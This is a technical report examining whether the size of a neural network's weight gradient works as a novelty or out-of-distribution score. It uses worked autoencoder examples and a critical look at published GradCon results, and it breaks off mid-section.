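# Training gradient magnitude as a novelty or out-of-distribution signal in neural networks

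## What novelty detection asks of a neural network

Novelty detection, also called anomaly detection or out-of-distribution detection, is the task of deciding whether an input resembles the data that a model learned from. Inputs that resemble the training data are in-distribution (ID), and inputs that do not are out-of-distribution (OOD). The models in this report are neural networks, which are functions with thousands to billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the data. Most novelty detectors use what a trained network computes when it receives an input. A smaller group uses how much the weights would change if the network trained on that input.

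Neural networks need novelty detectors because they return an answer to any input of the right shape. A classifier for handwritten digits has ten outputs, one per digit, and none for "not a digit". Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to such a classifier, and its average confidence in the digit it picked was 91%. Part of the cause is the softmax, the last step of most classifiers, which exponentiates the raw class scores and divides each result by their sum. With two classes, a lead of 5 in the raw scores becomes a probability of 99.3%, so a network can easily report high confidence in a wrong answer, with no sign of the error. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a food classifier, which should reject a selfie instead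 of labeling it as a dish. Similarly, a self-driving car should hand control to the driver when the scene contains something that its training didn't cover.

### Scores and thresholds

Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as a point where normal data has low probability density, $p^+(x) \le \tau$ for some small $\tau$. They note that some authors divide the concept further: if cats are normal, a dog is an anomaly, a rare breed of cat is an outlier and a newly bred cat is a novelty. They don't keep this distinction because the same methods apply to all three.

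Nobody knows $p^+$ for photographs or text, so a detector instead computes one number for each input, the anomaly score, and compares it with a threshold. Likelihoods from a generative model that estimates the density can serve as the score, but they can rank novel images as more normal than the training data. The direction of the score varies between papers. Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2018), in *Are generative deep models for novelty detection truly better?*, use a high score to mean anomalous, while Yang and colleagues describe a confidence score, where a low score means anomalous.

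An engineer can set the threshold using only normal data. Suppose she holds back 1,000 normal inputs from training, scores them, and finds that the 950th-lowest score is 4.2. If higher scores indicate novelty and she sets the threshold at 4.2, the detector will accept about 95% of future normal inputs and raise false alarms on the other 5%. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed anomalies. She cannot tell from normal data alone how many anomalies the detector will miss at 4.2.

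*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) restates the known result that the best possible novelty score for an input $x$ is the ratio $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$, the density of novel inputs at $x$ over the density of normal ones. No other score catches more novel inputs at the same rate of false alarms. But whoever deploys a detector rarely knows what sort of novelty will turn up, so the numerator is usually unknown, and every practical score relies on an assumption about what novel inputs have in common. For gradient scores, the assumption is that a novel input would produce a larger training gradient than a normal one.

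### AUROC and FPR95

Published comparisons mainly use two metrics. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher anomaly score than a random ID input. If four ID inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and three OOD inputs score 4, 5 and 9, the OOD input scores higher in ten of the twelve pairs (4 and 5 are both below 6), so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. A score with an AUROC of 0.2 is still informative, but it tends to rank inputs backwards. Flipping its sign would give 0.8, but an engineer with only ID data cannot tell that the sign needs flipping.

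FPR95 evaluates the detector at one threshold instead of averaging over all thresholds. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as normal when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. If 60 of 200 novel inputs score below the threshold of 4.2 from the earlier example, FPR95 is 30%.

Two detectors with the same AUROC can have very different FPR95 values. A detector that scores 90% of novel inputs above every normal input and the remaining 10% below every normal input has an AUROC of 0.90 and an FPR95 of 10%. A second detector gives all novel inputs the same score, above 90% of the normal inputs and below the top 10%. Its AUROC is also 0.90, but its FPR95 is 100% because every novel input falls below the threshold.

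FPR95 also has two definitions. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, count ID inputs as the positive class, which gives the definition above. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) counts OOD inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. AUROC is the same under both conventions, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out.

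Neither number depends on how rare novelty is, which makes results comparable but also makes them look better than they are. If 10 inputs in 10,000 are novel, a threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs produces about 500 false alarms while detecting at most 10 novel inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which changes with the base rate.

### The two usual tests

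The first kind of test treats one class of a labelled dataset as normal and the rest as novel. With MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, the experimenter trains a model on the zeros alone and checks whether its scores separate new zeros from the digits 1 to 9. The experimenter then repeats this with each other digit as the normal class and averages the results of the ten models. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) calls this procedure ubiquitous in the deep anomaly detection literature. In a variant, the novel images show the same class under different conditions. In *Backpropagated Gradient Representations for Anomaly Detection* (2020), Kwon, Prabhushankar and colleagues train on clean pictures of traffic signs and test on the same signs under rain, snow, haze or blur.

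The second kind takes the novel inputs from a different dataset. For example, the model trains on all classes of CIFAR-10 (60,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles), and the novel inputs come from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. This suits classifiers, which need several classes to train on. The benchmark suite *OpenOOD* (2022) sorts such pairings into near-OOD and far-OOD. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which contain photographs of other kinds of things, and the far sets include SVHN, MNIST digits and pictures of textures. The datasets can overlap, so a "novel" image may well show a familiar class. For this reason, *OpenOOD* removes 2,502 images from TinyImageNet for its CIFAR-100 benchmark.

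Far-OOD sets differ from the training data in style as well as content, so a detector can do well on them by reacting to sharpness, colour or background without detecting that the object is new. The near-OOD sets and the one-class test remove most of these style differences. The near and far labels are somewhat loose, though. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) allows sets to be grouped either by meaning or by how hard they are in practice, and the 2022 version counts pictures of clothing as near-OOD for MNIST because they share its plain background.

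Test results also depend on what data the experimenter could use for tuning. Liang and colleagues tuned their detector on 1,000 images from each OOD dataset and tested it on the rest. A deployed detector has no such sample to tune on, and a comparison between a tuned method and an untuned one is hard to interpret.

### Autoencoders and reconstruction error

One-class tests call for a model that can learn without labels, and the standard choice is the autoencoder, a network that learns to copy its input through a bottleneck. An encoder $f_\theta$ turns the input $x$ into a short code $z = f_\theta(x)$, and a decoder $g_\phi$ turns the code back into a copy $\hat{x} = g_\phi(z)$. The symbols $\theta$ and $\phi$ stand for the weights of the two halves. Training minimises the reconstruction error, in the simplest case the squared distance between input and copy:

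$$L(x) = \| x - g_\phi(f_\theta(x)) \|^2 .$$

If an image has three pixels with brightness 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, and its copy has 0.8, 0.1 and 0.4, the error is $0.1^2 + 0^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.17$. Because the code has fewer numbers than the input, the network cannot pass the pixels through unchanged. It has to use regularities in the training data, and the hope is that an input without those regularities will be copied badly. The error can then be used as an anomaly score, with a high score indicating a novel input. However, some anomalies are copied well, which Ruff and colleagues list among the known faults of the approach.

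A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds a constraint on the code. For each input the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every entry of the code, and the decoder works from a random draw, $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$ with $\epsilon$ from a standard normal distribution. The loss has two parts:

$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\,\| x - g_\phi(z) \|^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\,q_\theta(z|x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\,\big].$$

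The first part is the reconstruction error, averaged over the random draws. The second is the latent loss, which pulls the code distribution $q_\theta(z|x)$ towards a standard normal by penalising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The factor $\lambda$ sets its weight. For normal distributions the divergence is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln\sigma_j^2)$, so a code entry with standard deviation 1 adds 0 if its mean is 0 and 4.5 if its mean is 3. Pulling codes towards the standard normal also lets a VAE generate new samples by decoding draws from that distribution. For detection, the latent loss gives a second score, since an input whose code lands far from the centre may be novel even if its reconstruction error is low.

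### From the loss to the weight gradient

Reconstruction error is an example of a loss, a single number that measures how far a network's output is from its target. An autoencoder's target is the input itself, and a classifier's is the correct label. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss small. After a forward pass computes the loss from the input, backpropagation applies the chain rule backwards, layer by layer, to find the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. Together, these rates form the weight gradient, $\nabla_w L$. A basic training step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla_w L$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

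A gradient-based detector usually computes the gradient for one input and reduces it to a single number, without updating the weights. That number is usually the gradient norm, which measures the gradient's size as either the sum of the absolute values of its entries (L1) or its Euclidean length (L2). For a network with two weights and gradient (3, −4), the L1 norm is 7 and the L2 norm is 5.

Backpropagation can also continue to the input and compute the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel. This input gradient differs from the gradient with respect to the weights. Suppose a model with a single weight predicts $wx$ for a target $y$, with loss $(y - wx)^2$, and $w = 2$, $x = 3$, $y = 7$. The prediction is 6 and the loss is 1. The derivative with respect to the weight is $-2x(y - wx) = -6$, and the derivative with respect to the input is $-2w(y - wx) = -4$. The weight derivative shows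 how to adjust the model to reduce the loss on this input, while the input derivative shows how to adjust the input with the model held fixed.

Some well-known detectors use the second kind, the gradient with respect to the input. ODIN (Liang and colleagues) shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the classifier's top probability, runs the altered image through the network, and labels the image novel if the new top probability is below a threshold. *Energy-Based Anomaly Detection and Localization* (Genc, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) uses the gradient of a model's log-density with respect to the image. This gradient has one entry per pixel and colour channel, so it can also serve as a heat map of where a manufactured part may be defective, and its norm gives a score for the whole image. Both methods are sometimes described as gradient-based, but their results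 are weak evidence about weight gradients.

The single-weight model also shows that the gradient can grow while the required update, the smallest change of weights that would make a model fit an input, shrinks. To fit its input exactly, the weight would have to move from 2 to 7/3, a change of one third. If instead $x = 30$ and $y = 61$, the loss is still 1, but the gradient goes from −6 to −60 and the required update falls to one thirtieth. The gradient norm is only a proxy for the required update because it measures how steep the loss is at the current weights, not how far they are from a minimum.

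### The digit 0 and the digit 5

Kwon and colleagues explain the idea with an autoencoder trained on zeros and then shown a 5. It has learned to draw curved edges from the zeros, so it copies the curves at the top and bottom of the 5 fairly well but fails on the straight strokes in the middle. Reconstruction error measures how bad the copy is. The weight gradient describes how the weights would have to change to draw the strokes correctly, and they claim that a 5 requires a more drastic change than another zero would. In a second paper, *Novelty Detection Through Model-Based Characterization of Neural Networks*, Kwon, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2020) describe reconstruction error as a data perspective on novelty and the weight gradient as a model perspective.

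The three competing families of novelty score are reconstruction error, other activation-based scores, and gradient scores. Reconstruction error is the oldest alternative to gradient scores and the most closely related, because an autoencoder's gradient comes from backpropagating that error. It needs only a forward pass, as do the other activation-based scores, such as the latent loss of a VAE, the top softmax probability of a classifier, or the distance between an input's hidden features and those of the training data. Gradient scores also need a backward pass, which adds computation, and a loss, which is awkward for a classifier when the new input's correct label is unknown. They depend on whatever the loss responds to, whereas the ideal ratio of Paplhám and colleagues depends only on how densely normal and novel inputs occur. For autoencoders, the dispute is therefore about what the weight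 gradient contains besides the reconstruction error.

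## What the size of a weight gradient measures in an autoencoder

Kwon and colleagues interpret the weight gradient as the change a network needs to represent an input. This interpretation holds only partly in an autoencoder small enough to solve by hand, where the gradient norm is the size of the reconstruction error multiplied by the length of the code that the decoder receives. A long code can therefore raise the score of a well-reconstructed input, and a code of zero length reduces the score of a badly reconstructed one to zero.

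### The two gradients of a linear autoencoder

A linear autoencoder consists of an encoder matrix $W_e$ and a decoder matrix $W_d$, with no activation functions. It maps an input $x$ to a code $z = W_e x$, then maps the code to a copy of the input, $\hat{x} = W_d z$. The residual is $r = x - \hat{x}$, and the loss is half its squared length, $L = \tfrac{1}{2}\|r\|^2$, so that no factor of 2 appears in the derivatives.

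Raising the decoder weight in row $i$ and column $j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises entry $i$ of the copy by $\varepsilon z_j$, which changes the loss by $-\varepsilon r_i z_j$. Collecting these rates for all the decoder weights gives

$$\nabla_{W_d} L = -\,r z^{\top}, \qquad \|\nabla_{W_d} L\| = \|r\|\,\|z\| .$$

The norm is a simple product because the L2 norm of a column times a row is the product of their lengths. A change in the encoder reaches the copy only through the decoder, so its gradient contains the residual multiplied by the decoder's transpose:

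$$\nabla_{W_e} L = -\,(W_d^{\top} r)\, x^{\top}, \qquad \|\nabla_{W_e} L\| = \|W_d^{\top} r\|\,\|x\| .$$

*Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) gives both gradients summed over a dataset. It also restates the classical result that, when the network is trained to the lowest loss, $W_d W_e$ projects every input orthogonally onto the subspace of the top principal components, the directions in which the training data vary most. The residual is then perpendicular to everything the decoder can produce, so $W_d^{\top} r = 0$ and the encoder gradient is zero for every input, normal or novel. The full gradient norm is therefore $\|r\|\,\|z\|$. This last step and the other single-input calculations below are elementary algebra worked out for this report, except where a source is named.

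### Three inputs

Suppose the training set has four points, (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), and the code has one entry. The data vary more along the first axis than the second, so the trained network keeps the first coordinate and drops the second. One solution has encoder weights (1, 0) and decoder weights (1, 0), with no biases. The table shows one training point and two new inputs.

| Input | Code | Copy | Error $\tfrac{1}{2}\|r\|^2$ | Gradient norm |
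|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 5) | 0 | (0, 0) | 12.5 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | 3 | (3, 0) | 0.5 | 3 |
| (10, 0.5) | 10 | (10, 0) | 0.125 | 5 |

The two scores rank the inputs in opposite orders. The input with the worst reconstruction, (0, 5), has a gradient of zero because its residual is multiplied by a code of zero. A detector that flags large gradient norms would therefore rate it as more normal than every training point.

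All the copies that this decoder can produce lie on a line through the origin, and changing the decoder weights can tilt that line. A slight tilt moves the line a long way at ten units from the origin, so the error on (10, 0.5) responds strongly. The point (0, 5) is directly above the origin, where the line pivots, so a slight tilt brings the line no closer to it, to first order. Kwon and colleagues draw a similar picture, in which reconstructed images lie on a plane and the gradient is the movement that would take in an abnormal image, but their picture leaves out the effect of distance from the origin.

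Statisticians call the same effect leverage. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) use it to motivate gradient scores in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*. In linear regression, a data point's leverage, or hat-value, is the rate at which its fitted prediction changes with its own target value, and outliers tend to have high leverage. In the decoder, though, leverage depends on the code, and an input far from the training data can have a code of zero.

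*Complex-Valued Autoencoders* (2011) proves that wherever the gradient of a full-rank linear autoencoder's training loss is zero, the network reproduces some principal directions of the data exactly and maps the rest to zero. This blind spot therefore includes every input made up only of the deleted directions, because its code is zero. Few real images would consist only of those directions, but the score is continuous, so an input whose code is close to zero gets a low score even when its residual is large.

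The high score for the input (10, 0.5) is harder to judge. No training point lies beyond 3 on the first axis, so a detector that flags this input may well be right, and reconstruction error would miss it. But if the input is only a brighter version of a familiar picture, the score is a false alarm, and the gradient norm can't distinguish these two cases.

At (100, 0), further out along the axis, the code is very large but the residual is zero, so both scores are zero. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that, for a linear autoencoder, inputs with zero residual exist at any distance from the training data. It also constructs an example with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The normal data in this example lie on the diagonal of a plane, and a network that copies them perfectly also copies points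 arbitrarily far up the diagonal. Any score that multiplies the residual by another quantity is zero for all these inputs, so it cannot detect them.

Kunin and colleagues show that weight decay, a common addition to the loss that penalises large weights, shrinks the copies towards zero. If it shrinks them to 90% in the example, the input (10, 0) has a residual of (1, 0), and the gradient norm over both matrices is about 13.4 even though the input lies on the learned axis. The encoder gradient is no longer zero, and for inputs on the axis the gradient norm grows with the square of their distance from the origin. That makes (100, 0) detectable, but also raises the scores of ordinary inputs with long codes.

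Without weight decay, two autoencoders with identical outputs can rank inputs differently by novelty. Doubling the encoder weights and halving the decoder weights leaves every output unchanged but doubles the code, and with it the decoder gradient. More generally, Kunin and colleagues note that any invertible matrix can transform the code if the decoder undoes it. If the code has one entry, the transformation multiplies all scores by the same factor, which a new threshold can correct for. If the code has two or more entries, the transformation can stretch one of them and change which inputs score highest. Weight decay allows only rotations and reflections of the code, which preserve its length.

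### What an output bias changes

Most decoders also have an output bias, a vector $b$ added to the copy, so that $\hat{x} = W_d z + b$. Its gradient is $-r$, the residual itself with nothing multiplying it. Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, treats a bias as one more weight with a constant input of 1. On that view the code gains an entry that is never zero, and the gradient norm becomes

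$$\|r\|\sqrt{\|z\|^2 + 1} .$$

The four training points average to zero, so training leaves the bias at zero and the copies stay the same. The input (0, 5) now has a gradient norm of 5, and (3, 1) has 3.16. An input with a code of zero can now have a nonzero gradient because the bias lets the line shift as well as tilt. Large codes still inflate the norm because tilting the line moves it more at points farther from the pivot. The input (10, 0.5) has a norm of 5.02, slightly above that of (0, 5), although its reconstruction error is a hundredth as large.

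A designer could also use the bias gradient alone. Its L2 norm is $\|r\|$, which ranks inputs exactly as reconstruction error does.

### The gradient and the required update

In the earlier model with a single weight, the gradient grew while the required update shrank. The same split can occur in any network. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the output, the matrix that states how fast each output entry changes with each weight. For a small change of weights $\delta$, the copy moves by about $J\delta$. The loss gradient is $-J^{\top} r$, so a training step moves the weights along $J^{\top} r$. To fit the input, the copy has to move by exactly $r$, and the shortest first-order change that achieves this is

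$$\delta^{*} = J^{\top}(J J^{\top})^{-1} r .$$

*Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard et al., 2021) derives this formula for the smallest weight change that moves a network's output in a chosen direction. The paper uses it to measure how similarly a network treats two inputs, not to detect novelty. The expressions for the size of the gradient and the size of the required update differ only in the middle factor. The gradient is large and the required update is small where the weights strongly influence the output.

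In the example without biases, the gradient norm is $\|r\|\,\|z\|$ and the length of the first-order update is $\|r\|/\|z\|$. The training point (3, 1) has a gradient norm of 3 and needs an update of length 0.33, while (10, 0.5) has a larger gradient norm, 5, but needs a smaller update, 0.05. For (0, 5), the matrix $JJ^{\top}$ has no inverse, and no first-order update fits the input.

A larger change, setting the encoder weights to (1, 1) and the decoder weights to (0, 1), does copy (0, 5) perfectly. Its length is $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.73, and no shorter change works. The exact minimum length is about 0.32 for (3, 1) and 0.05 for (10, 0.5). So (0, 5) is the most novel of the three inputs when measured by the required update, but the least novel when measured by gradient norm.

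*A Theoretical Framework for Target Propagation* (2020), a paper on alternatives to backpropagation, contrasts the two updates by the constraint each one meets. When a model has more weights than output errors, $\delta^{*}$ is the shortest update that removes the whole error of the linearised model. A gradient descent step is the shortest update that lowers the loss by a given tiny amount. The size of the weight change needed for a fixed small drop in loss is therefore the drop divided by the gradient norm, so a larger gradient means a smaller change. Lowering the loss by 0.01 takes a change of about 0.0033 for (3, 1) and 0.002 for (10, 0.5).

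This narrows what "drastic" can mean in the claim by Kwon and colleagues, but it does not make the claim false. With a fixed learning rate, a larger gradient moves the weights further in a single training step.

At the principal-component solution, the product of the gradient norm and the size of the required update is exactly $\|r\|^2$, or twice the reconstruction error. This product is 3 × 0.33 for (3, 1) and 5 × 0.05 for (10, 0.5). If all inputs have codes of about the same length, ranking them by gradient norm, required update or reconstruction error gives similar results, but the rankings can differ when code lengths vary. For any network in which $JJ^{\top}$ has an inverse, the product is at least $\|r\|^2$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A badly reconstructed input with a small gradient must therefore need a large first-order update, so a detector is wrong to ignore it because its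 gradient is small.

Charpiat and colleagues show that if every output entry has its own bias, $JJ^{\top}$ is always invertible, so every input has a first-order update. In the linear example, the update's length is $\|r\|/\sqrt{\|z\|^2+1}$.

The required update isn't an ideal novelty score either. Without biases, the exact version depends only on the direction of the input, so (0, 0.001), which is almost at the centre of the training data, requires the same change of 1.73 as (0, 5). With an output bias, shifting the bias by 0.001 is enough for (0, 0.001).

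Researchers usually settle for the gradient to save computation. In *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, Montazeran and Köthe (2025) consider retraining a model on each new input to see how much its parameters change, but reject this because it takes too much computation. They adopt an approximation from earlier work that rescales the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, but their score replaces that matrix with the identity, which leaves the plain squared norm of the gradient. Any theoretical support for the retraining idea carries over to the plain norm only where the weights have a similar influence on the output for all inputs.

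### Deeper networks

In a deep network the same product appears at every layer. Write $h_{l-1}$ for the activations entering layer $l$, and $\delta_l$ for the backpropagated error, the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs before its activation function. Goodfellow shows that for one input to a fully connected layer

$$\|\nabla_{W_l} L\|^2 = \|\delta_l\|^2\,\|h_{l-1}\|^2 .$$

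*Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reproduces the weight gradient as the outer product of the backpropagated error and the incoming activation, then extends the calculation to convolutions. In the linear decoder, these two factors are minus the residual and the code. Anything that changes either factor changes the score, whether or not it is related to novelty.

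The gradient norm depends on brightness, so a dim image of something new can easily score lower than a bright image of something familiar. The activations entering the first layer are the pixels, and they are a factor in that layer's gradient. In a ReLU autoencoder without biases, halving an image's brightness halves every activation, the reconstruction and the residual, which reduces the gradient norm to a quarter. In the linear example, halving (3, 1) to (1.5, 0.5) reduces the gradient norm from 3 to 0.75, while the required update stays at one third.

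Inactive units make parts of the gradient zero. When a ReLU unit receives a negative value, its output and slope are both zero. The weights leaving it get no gradient because their incoming activation is zero, and the weights entering it get none because no error passes back through it. Charpiat and colleagues describe the gradient of a network's output as a list of activations, each multiplied by its potential impact on the output. An inactive unit contributes nothing to that list. If a novel input activates few units, its gradient may be small for the same reason that (0, 5) had none. Bouman and Heskes mention a proposal that novel data can produce smaller activations than normal data, in which case this effect could matter in practice.

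Saturation can shrink the backpropagated error even when the reconstruction is poor. A sigmoid output unit produces values between 0 and 1, and its curve is nearly flat at either end. Suppose a pixel is black, with value 0, and the reconstruction has 0.99. With half the squared error as the loss, the backpropagated error is the difference, 0.99, times the sigmoid's slope, 0.0099, or less than 0.01. The pixel is almost as wrong as it can be, yet it contributes almost nothing to the gradient. Binary cross-entropy, the reconstruction loss that Kwon and colleagues used for their variational autoencoder, cancels the slope and leaves an error of 0.99. It does not cancel the slopes of saturated units in the hidden layers.

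In a convolutional layer, the gradient is no longer a simple product, because the layer applies the same weights at many positions in the image. Charpiat and colleagues point out that the gradient of a shared weight is the sum of its contributions from all those positions, so contributions of opposite sign can cancel. If two patches produce the same activations but the copy is too bright at one and equally too dark at the other, the pair adds nothing to the gradient of the shared weights. The output bias is also less of a safeguard, because a convolutional output layer normally has one bias per colour channel, not one per pixel. The gradient of each bias therefore contains the sum of the residuals over the image, which can be zero even for a very bad copy.

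The choice of layer also matters. Kwon and colleagues used the gradient from the first decoder layer to detect new classes, reasoning that layers near the code hold high-level information, and the gradient from the last decoder layer to detect blur, rain and other changes of condition. The product formula gives a more mechanical explanation of the difference. The last layer's gradient is the output error times the final hidden features, while the first decoder layer's gradient is the code times the error that travels back through the rest of the decoder. A stray white mark in a corner that was black in all the training images, where the last layer's weights are close to zero, changes the gradients of the output bias and the last layer, but hardly any of its error reaches the earlier layers.

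Adding up all the layers doesn't avoid the choice of layer. Dauncey and colleagues found that gradient norms differ by orders of magnitude between layers, both in Glow, an image generator that computes likelihoods, and in a diffusion model. The norm over the whole network therefore mostly reflects a few layers, and a useful signal in the others disappears in the total.

Normalisation, by contrast, brings the gradient norm closer to plain output error. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) analyses networks in which the length of the activations fluctuates around a fixed value at every depth. In these networks, the weight gradients follow the backpropagated error from layer to layer. *Not All Samples Are Created Equal* (2018), which deals with classifiers, argues that with careful initialisation and activation normalisation, most of the variation in gradient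 norm between inputs arises at the final layer. If the same holds in a normalised autoencoder, the incoming activations would hardly vary in length, and the gradient norm would measure little more than reconstruction error. Any information the norm adds to the error comes largely from differences in activation length, which many modern architectures suppress.

### Average and single-input gradients at a minimum

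Arguments for gradient scores often start from how training changes the gradient. Convergence to a minimum guarantees only that the average gradient over the training set is zero. Dauncey and colleagues make the stronger claim that the gradient should then be small for training points and large for points the network has not seen.

For the four training points, the decoder gradient is (0, −3) at (3, 1) and (−3, −1), and (0, 3) at (3, −1) and (−3, 1). These gradients add up to zero, so gradient descent on the full set stops, but each has a norm of 3. Individual gradients are all zero only if the network reconstructs every point perfectly, which a bottleneck usually prevents. The more variation the code discards, the larger the gradients of normal inputs. With weight decay, even the sum of the reconstruction gradients isn't zero, because it has to balance the penalty's gradient.

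Noise has a similar effect. Charpiat and colleagues observe that when a network cannot fit the noise in its training labels, the gradients of the loss with respect to its outputs still point in random directions at convergence.

*Thinkback* (Yang and Rossi, 2021) corrects a classifier's score for this. Because training data still generate gradients at a local minimum, it divides each weight's squared gradient by its average over the training data, then adds up the results. In the linear example, the only weight with a nonzero gradient has an average square of 9, so the corrected scores are 1 for (3, 1), 2.8 for (10, 0.5) and 0 for (0, 5). The division expresses each squared gradient as a multiple of its training average, but (0, 5) still scores 0 because its gradient is zero.

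Training for longer doesn't reliably widen the gap in gradient norm between normal and novel inputs. Montazeran and Köthe trained Glow models on several image datasets and compared gradient norms at different stages. On complex data such as ImageNet32, a set of small, varied photographs, the gap grew during training. On simpler data such as house numbers, it shrank until the two groups overlapped. They conclude that models stopped early mostly detect novel inputs at least as well as fully trained ones. This is evidence against the idea that the signal comes from being close to a minimum of the training loss, although Glow models are not autoencoders.

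The flat-gradient intuition is literally true when an autoencoder memorises its training set. A non-linear autoencoder with enough capacity can do this even with a single code entry, by giving each image its own code value and having the decoder look the image up. Every training residual is then zero, and so is every training gradient. A threshold set at the 95th percentile of the training scores is also zero, so the detector flags every new normal input that the network doesn't copy perfectly. Normal inputs held out from training give a usable threshold, because their scores include the network's ordinary error on familiar inputs it hasn't memorised. Reconstruction error needs the same precaution, because it is also zero on a memorised training set.

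## Gradients against reconstruction error in autoencoder experiments

In two 2020 papers, Kwon and colleagues proposed using the weight gradient to detect anomalies with autoencoders, but they tested the plain gradient norm only once, on a single digit. Their AUROCs come from a classifier that takes the whole gradient as input and from a detector called GradCon, which scores the gradient's direction. In the published tables, both beat reconstruction error, by 0.04 to 0.72 AUROC. Much of the largest gap is due to a weak baseline, and outside researchers who reran the GradCon code got lower results.

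### The gradient norm on one digit

In *Novelty Detection Through Model-Based Characterization of Neural Networks*, Kwon and colleagues trained a VAE on MNIST images of the digit 5. For each test image, they computed the reconstruction error, the latent loss and the L2 norm of the reconstruction-error gradient at the first decoder layer. They drew histograms of each measure for fives and for other digits, and counted the images where the two histograms overlapped. The gradient norm had the smallest overlap.

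This is their most direct evidence that the size of the gradient carries information that the error does not, but it covers one digit and one network, and they report no AUROC. The norm at that layer depends on both the error and the length of the code, as the product formula shows. Code length alone probably does not explain the result, because the latent loss also rises as the code moves away from the origin, and it separated the digits less well. A score combining the error with the latent loss might have done as well as the norm, but they did not try one.

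### Classifiers trained on noisy images

The AUROCs in the same paper come from a different procedure. For each normal class, Kwon and colleagues trained a VAE and then three small classifiers with two linear layers each. The first classifier took the reconstruction error as a vector instead of a sum, the second took the latent loss entry by entry, and the third took the full gradient of the first decoder layer. Training a classifier requires both normal and anomalous examples, so they added Gaussian noise to normal images and used the noisy copies as stand-in anomalies.

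The test used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of clothes and accessories. The table shows the AUROCs averaged over the ten choices of normal class.

| Input to the classifier | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.230 | 0.818 | 0.542 |
| Latent loss | 0.718 | 0.741 | 0.562 |
| Gradient | 0.953 | 0.918 | 0.582 |

The 0.230 is well below chance. The classifier scored 0.916 when the digit 1 was normal, and between 0.043 and 0.293 for the other nine digits. Reversing the sign of its output for those nine would raise the average to 0.853, so the reconstruction errors did contain information about the digit, but the classifier's output ranked the images in the wrong order. It had learned to tell clean images from noisy ones, and it rated unfamiliar digits as less noisy than the familiar digit. Kwon and colleagues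 offer a similar explanation: digits fill only a small part of the image, and distorted normal images don't help a classifier learn a tight boundary around the normal class.

Summed reconstruction error is already a score, so it doesn't need a classifier. Ghafourian, Shui and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted collapse regularized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, report an average AUROC of 0.947 on one-class MNIST when they score a plain autoencoder by its error. Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2022), in *ARES*, get 0.917 and 0.970 from two autoencoder baselines, one plain and one variational, and 0.957 from principal component analysis, the linear counterpart of an autoencoder. The gradient classifier's 0.953 is in the middle of this range. On MNIST, then, most of the 0.72 gap comes from the classifier and its noisy training images.

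The GradCon paper offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Its comparison table lists a VAE at 0.970 on MNIST, but Kwon and colleagues don't state which of the VAE's losses they scored. The table's CIFAR-10 row for the VAE is identical to the latent-loss row in their baseline table, so the MNIST figure may also come from the latent loss. Ghafourian and colleagues list the same VAE value for each of the ten MNIST digits, so their row is probably not independent confirmation.

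The classifier test has a second problem, which also affects Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The gradient depends on both the reconstruction error and the code, so the gradient classifier had information about both, while each of the other two classifiers had information about only one. Kwon and colleagues attribute its advantage over the reconstruction-error classifier to directional information, because the gradient comes from backpropagating that error, but the information about the code could also explain some of the advantage. A fairer comparison would have included a classifier given both the reconstruction errors and the latent losses. None of the three classifiers used the gradient norm, so these AUROCs do not measure how well magnitude works by itself.

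### How GradCon trains and scores

GradCon, short for gradient constraint, drops the classifier and the noisy images. It trains an autoencoder so that normal images produce gradients that point in similar directions, then flags inputs whose gradients point elsewhere. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the reconstruction error with respect to the weights of decoder layer $i$, and let $\bar g_i$ be the average of that layer's gradients over all earlier training steps. With $n$ decoder layers, the gradient loss is

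$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{grad}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(\bar g_i, g_i).$$

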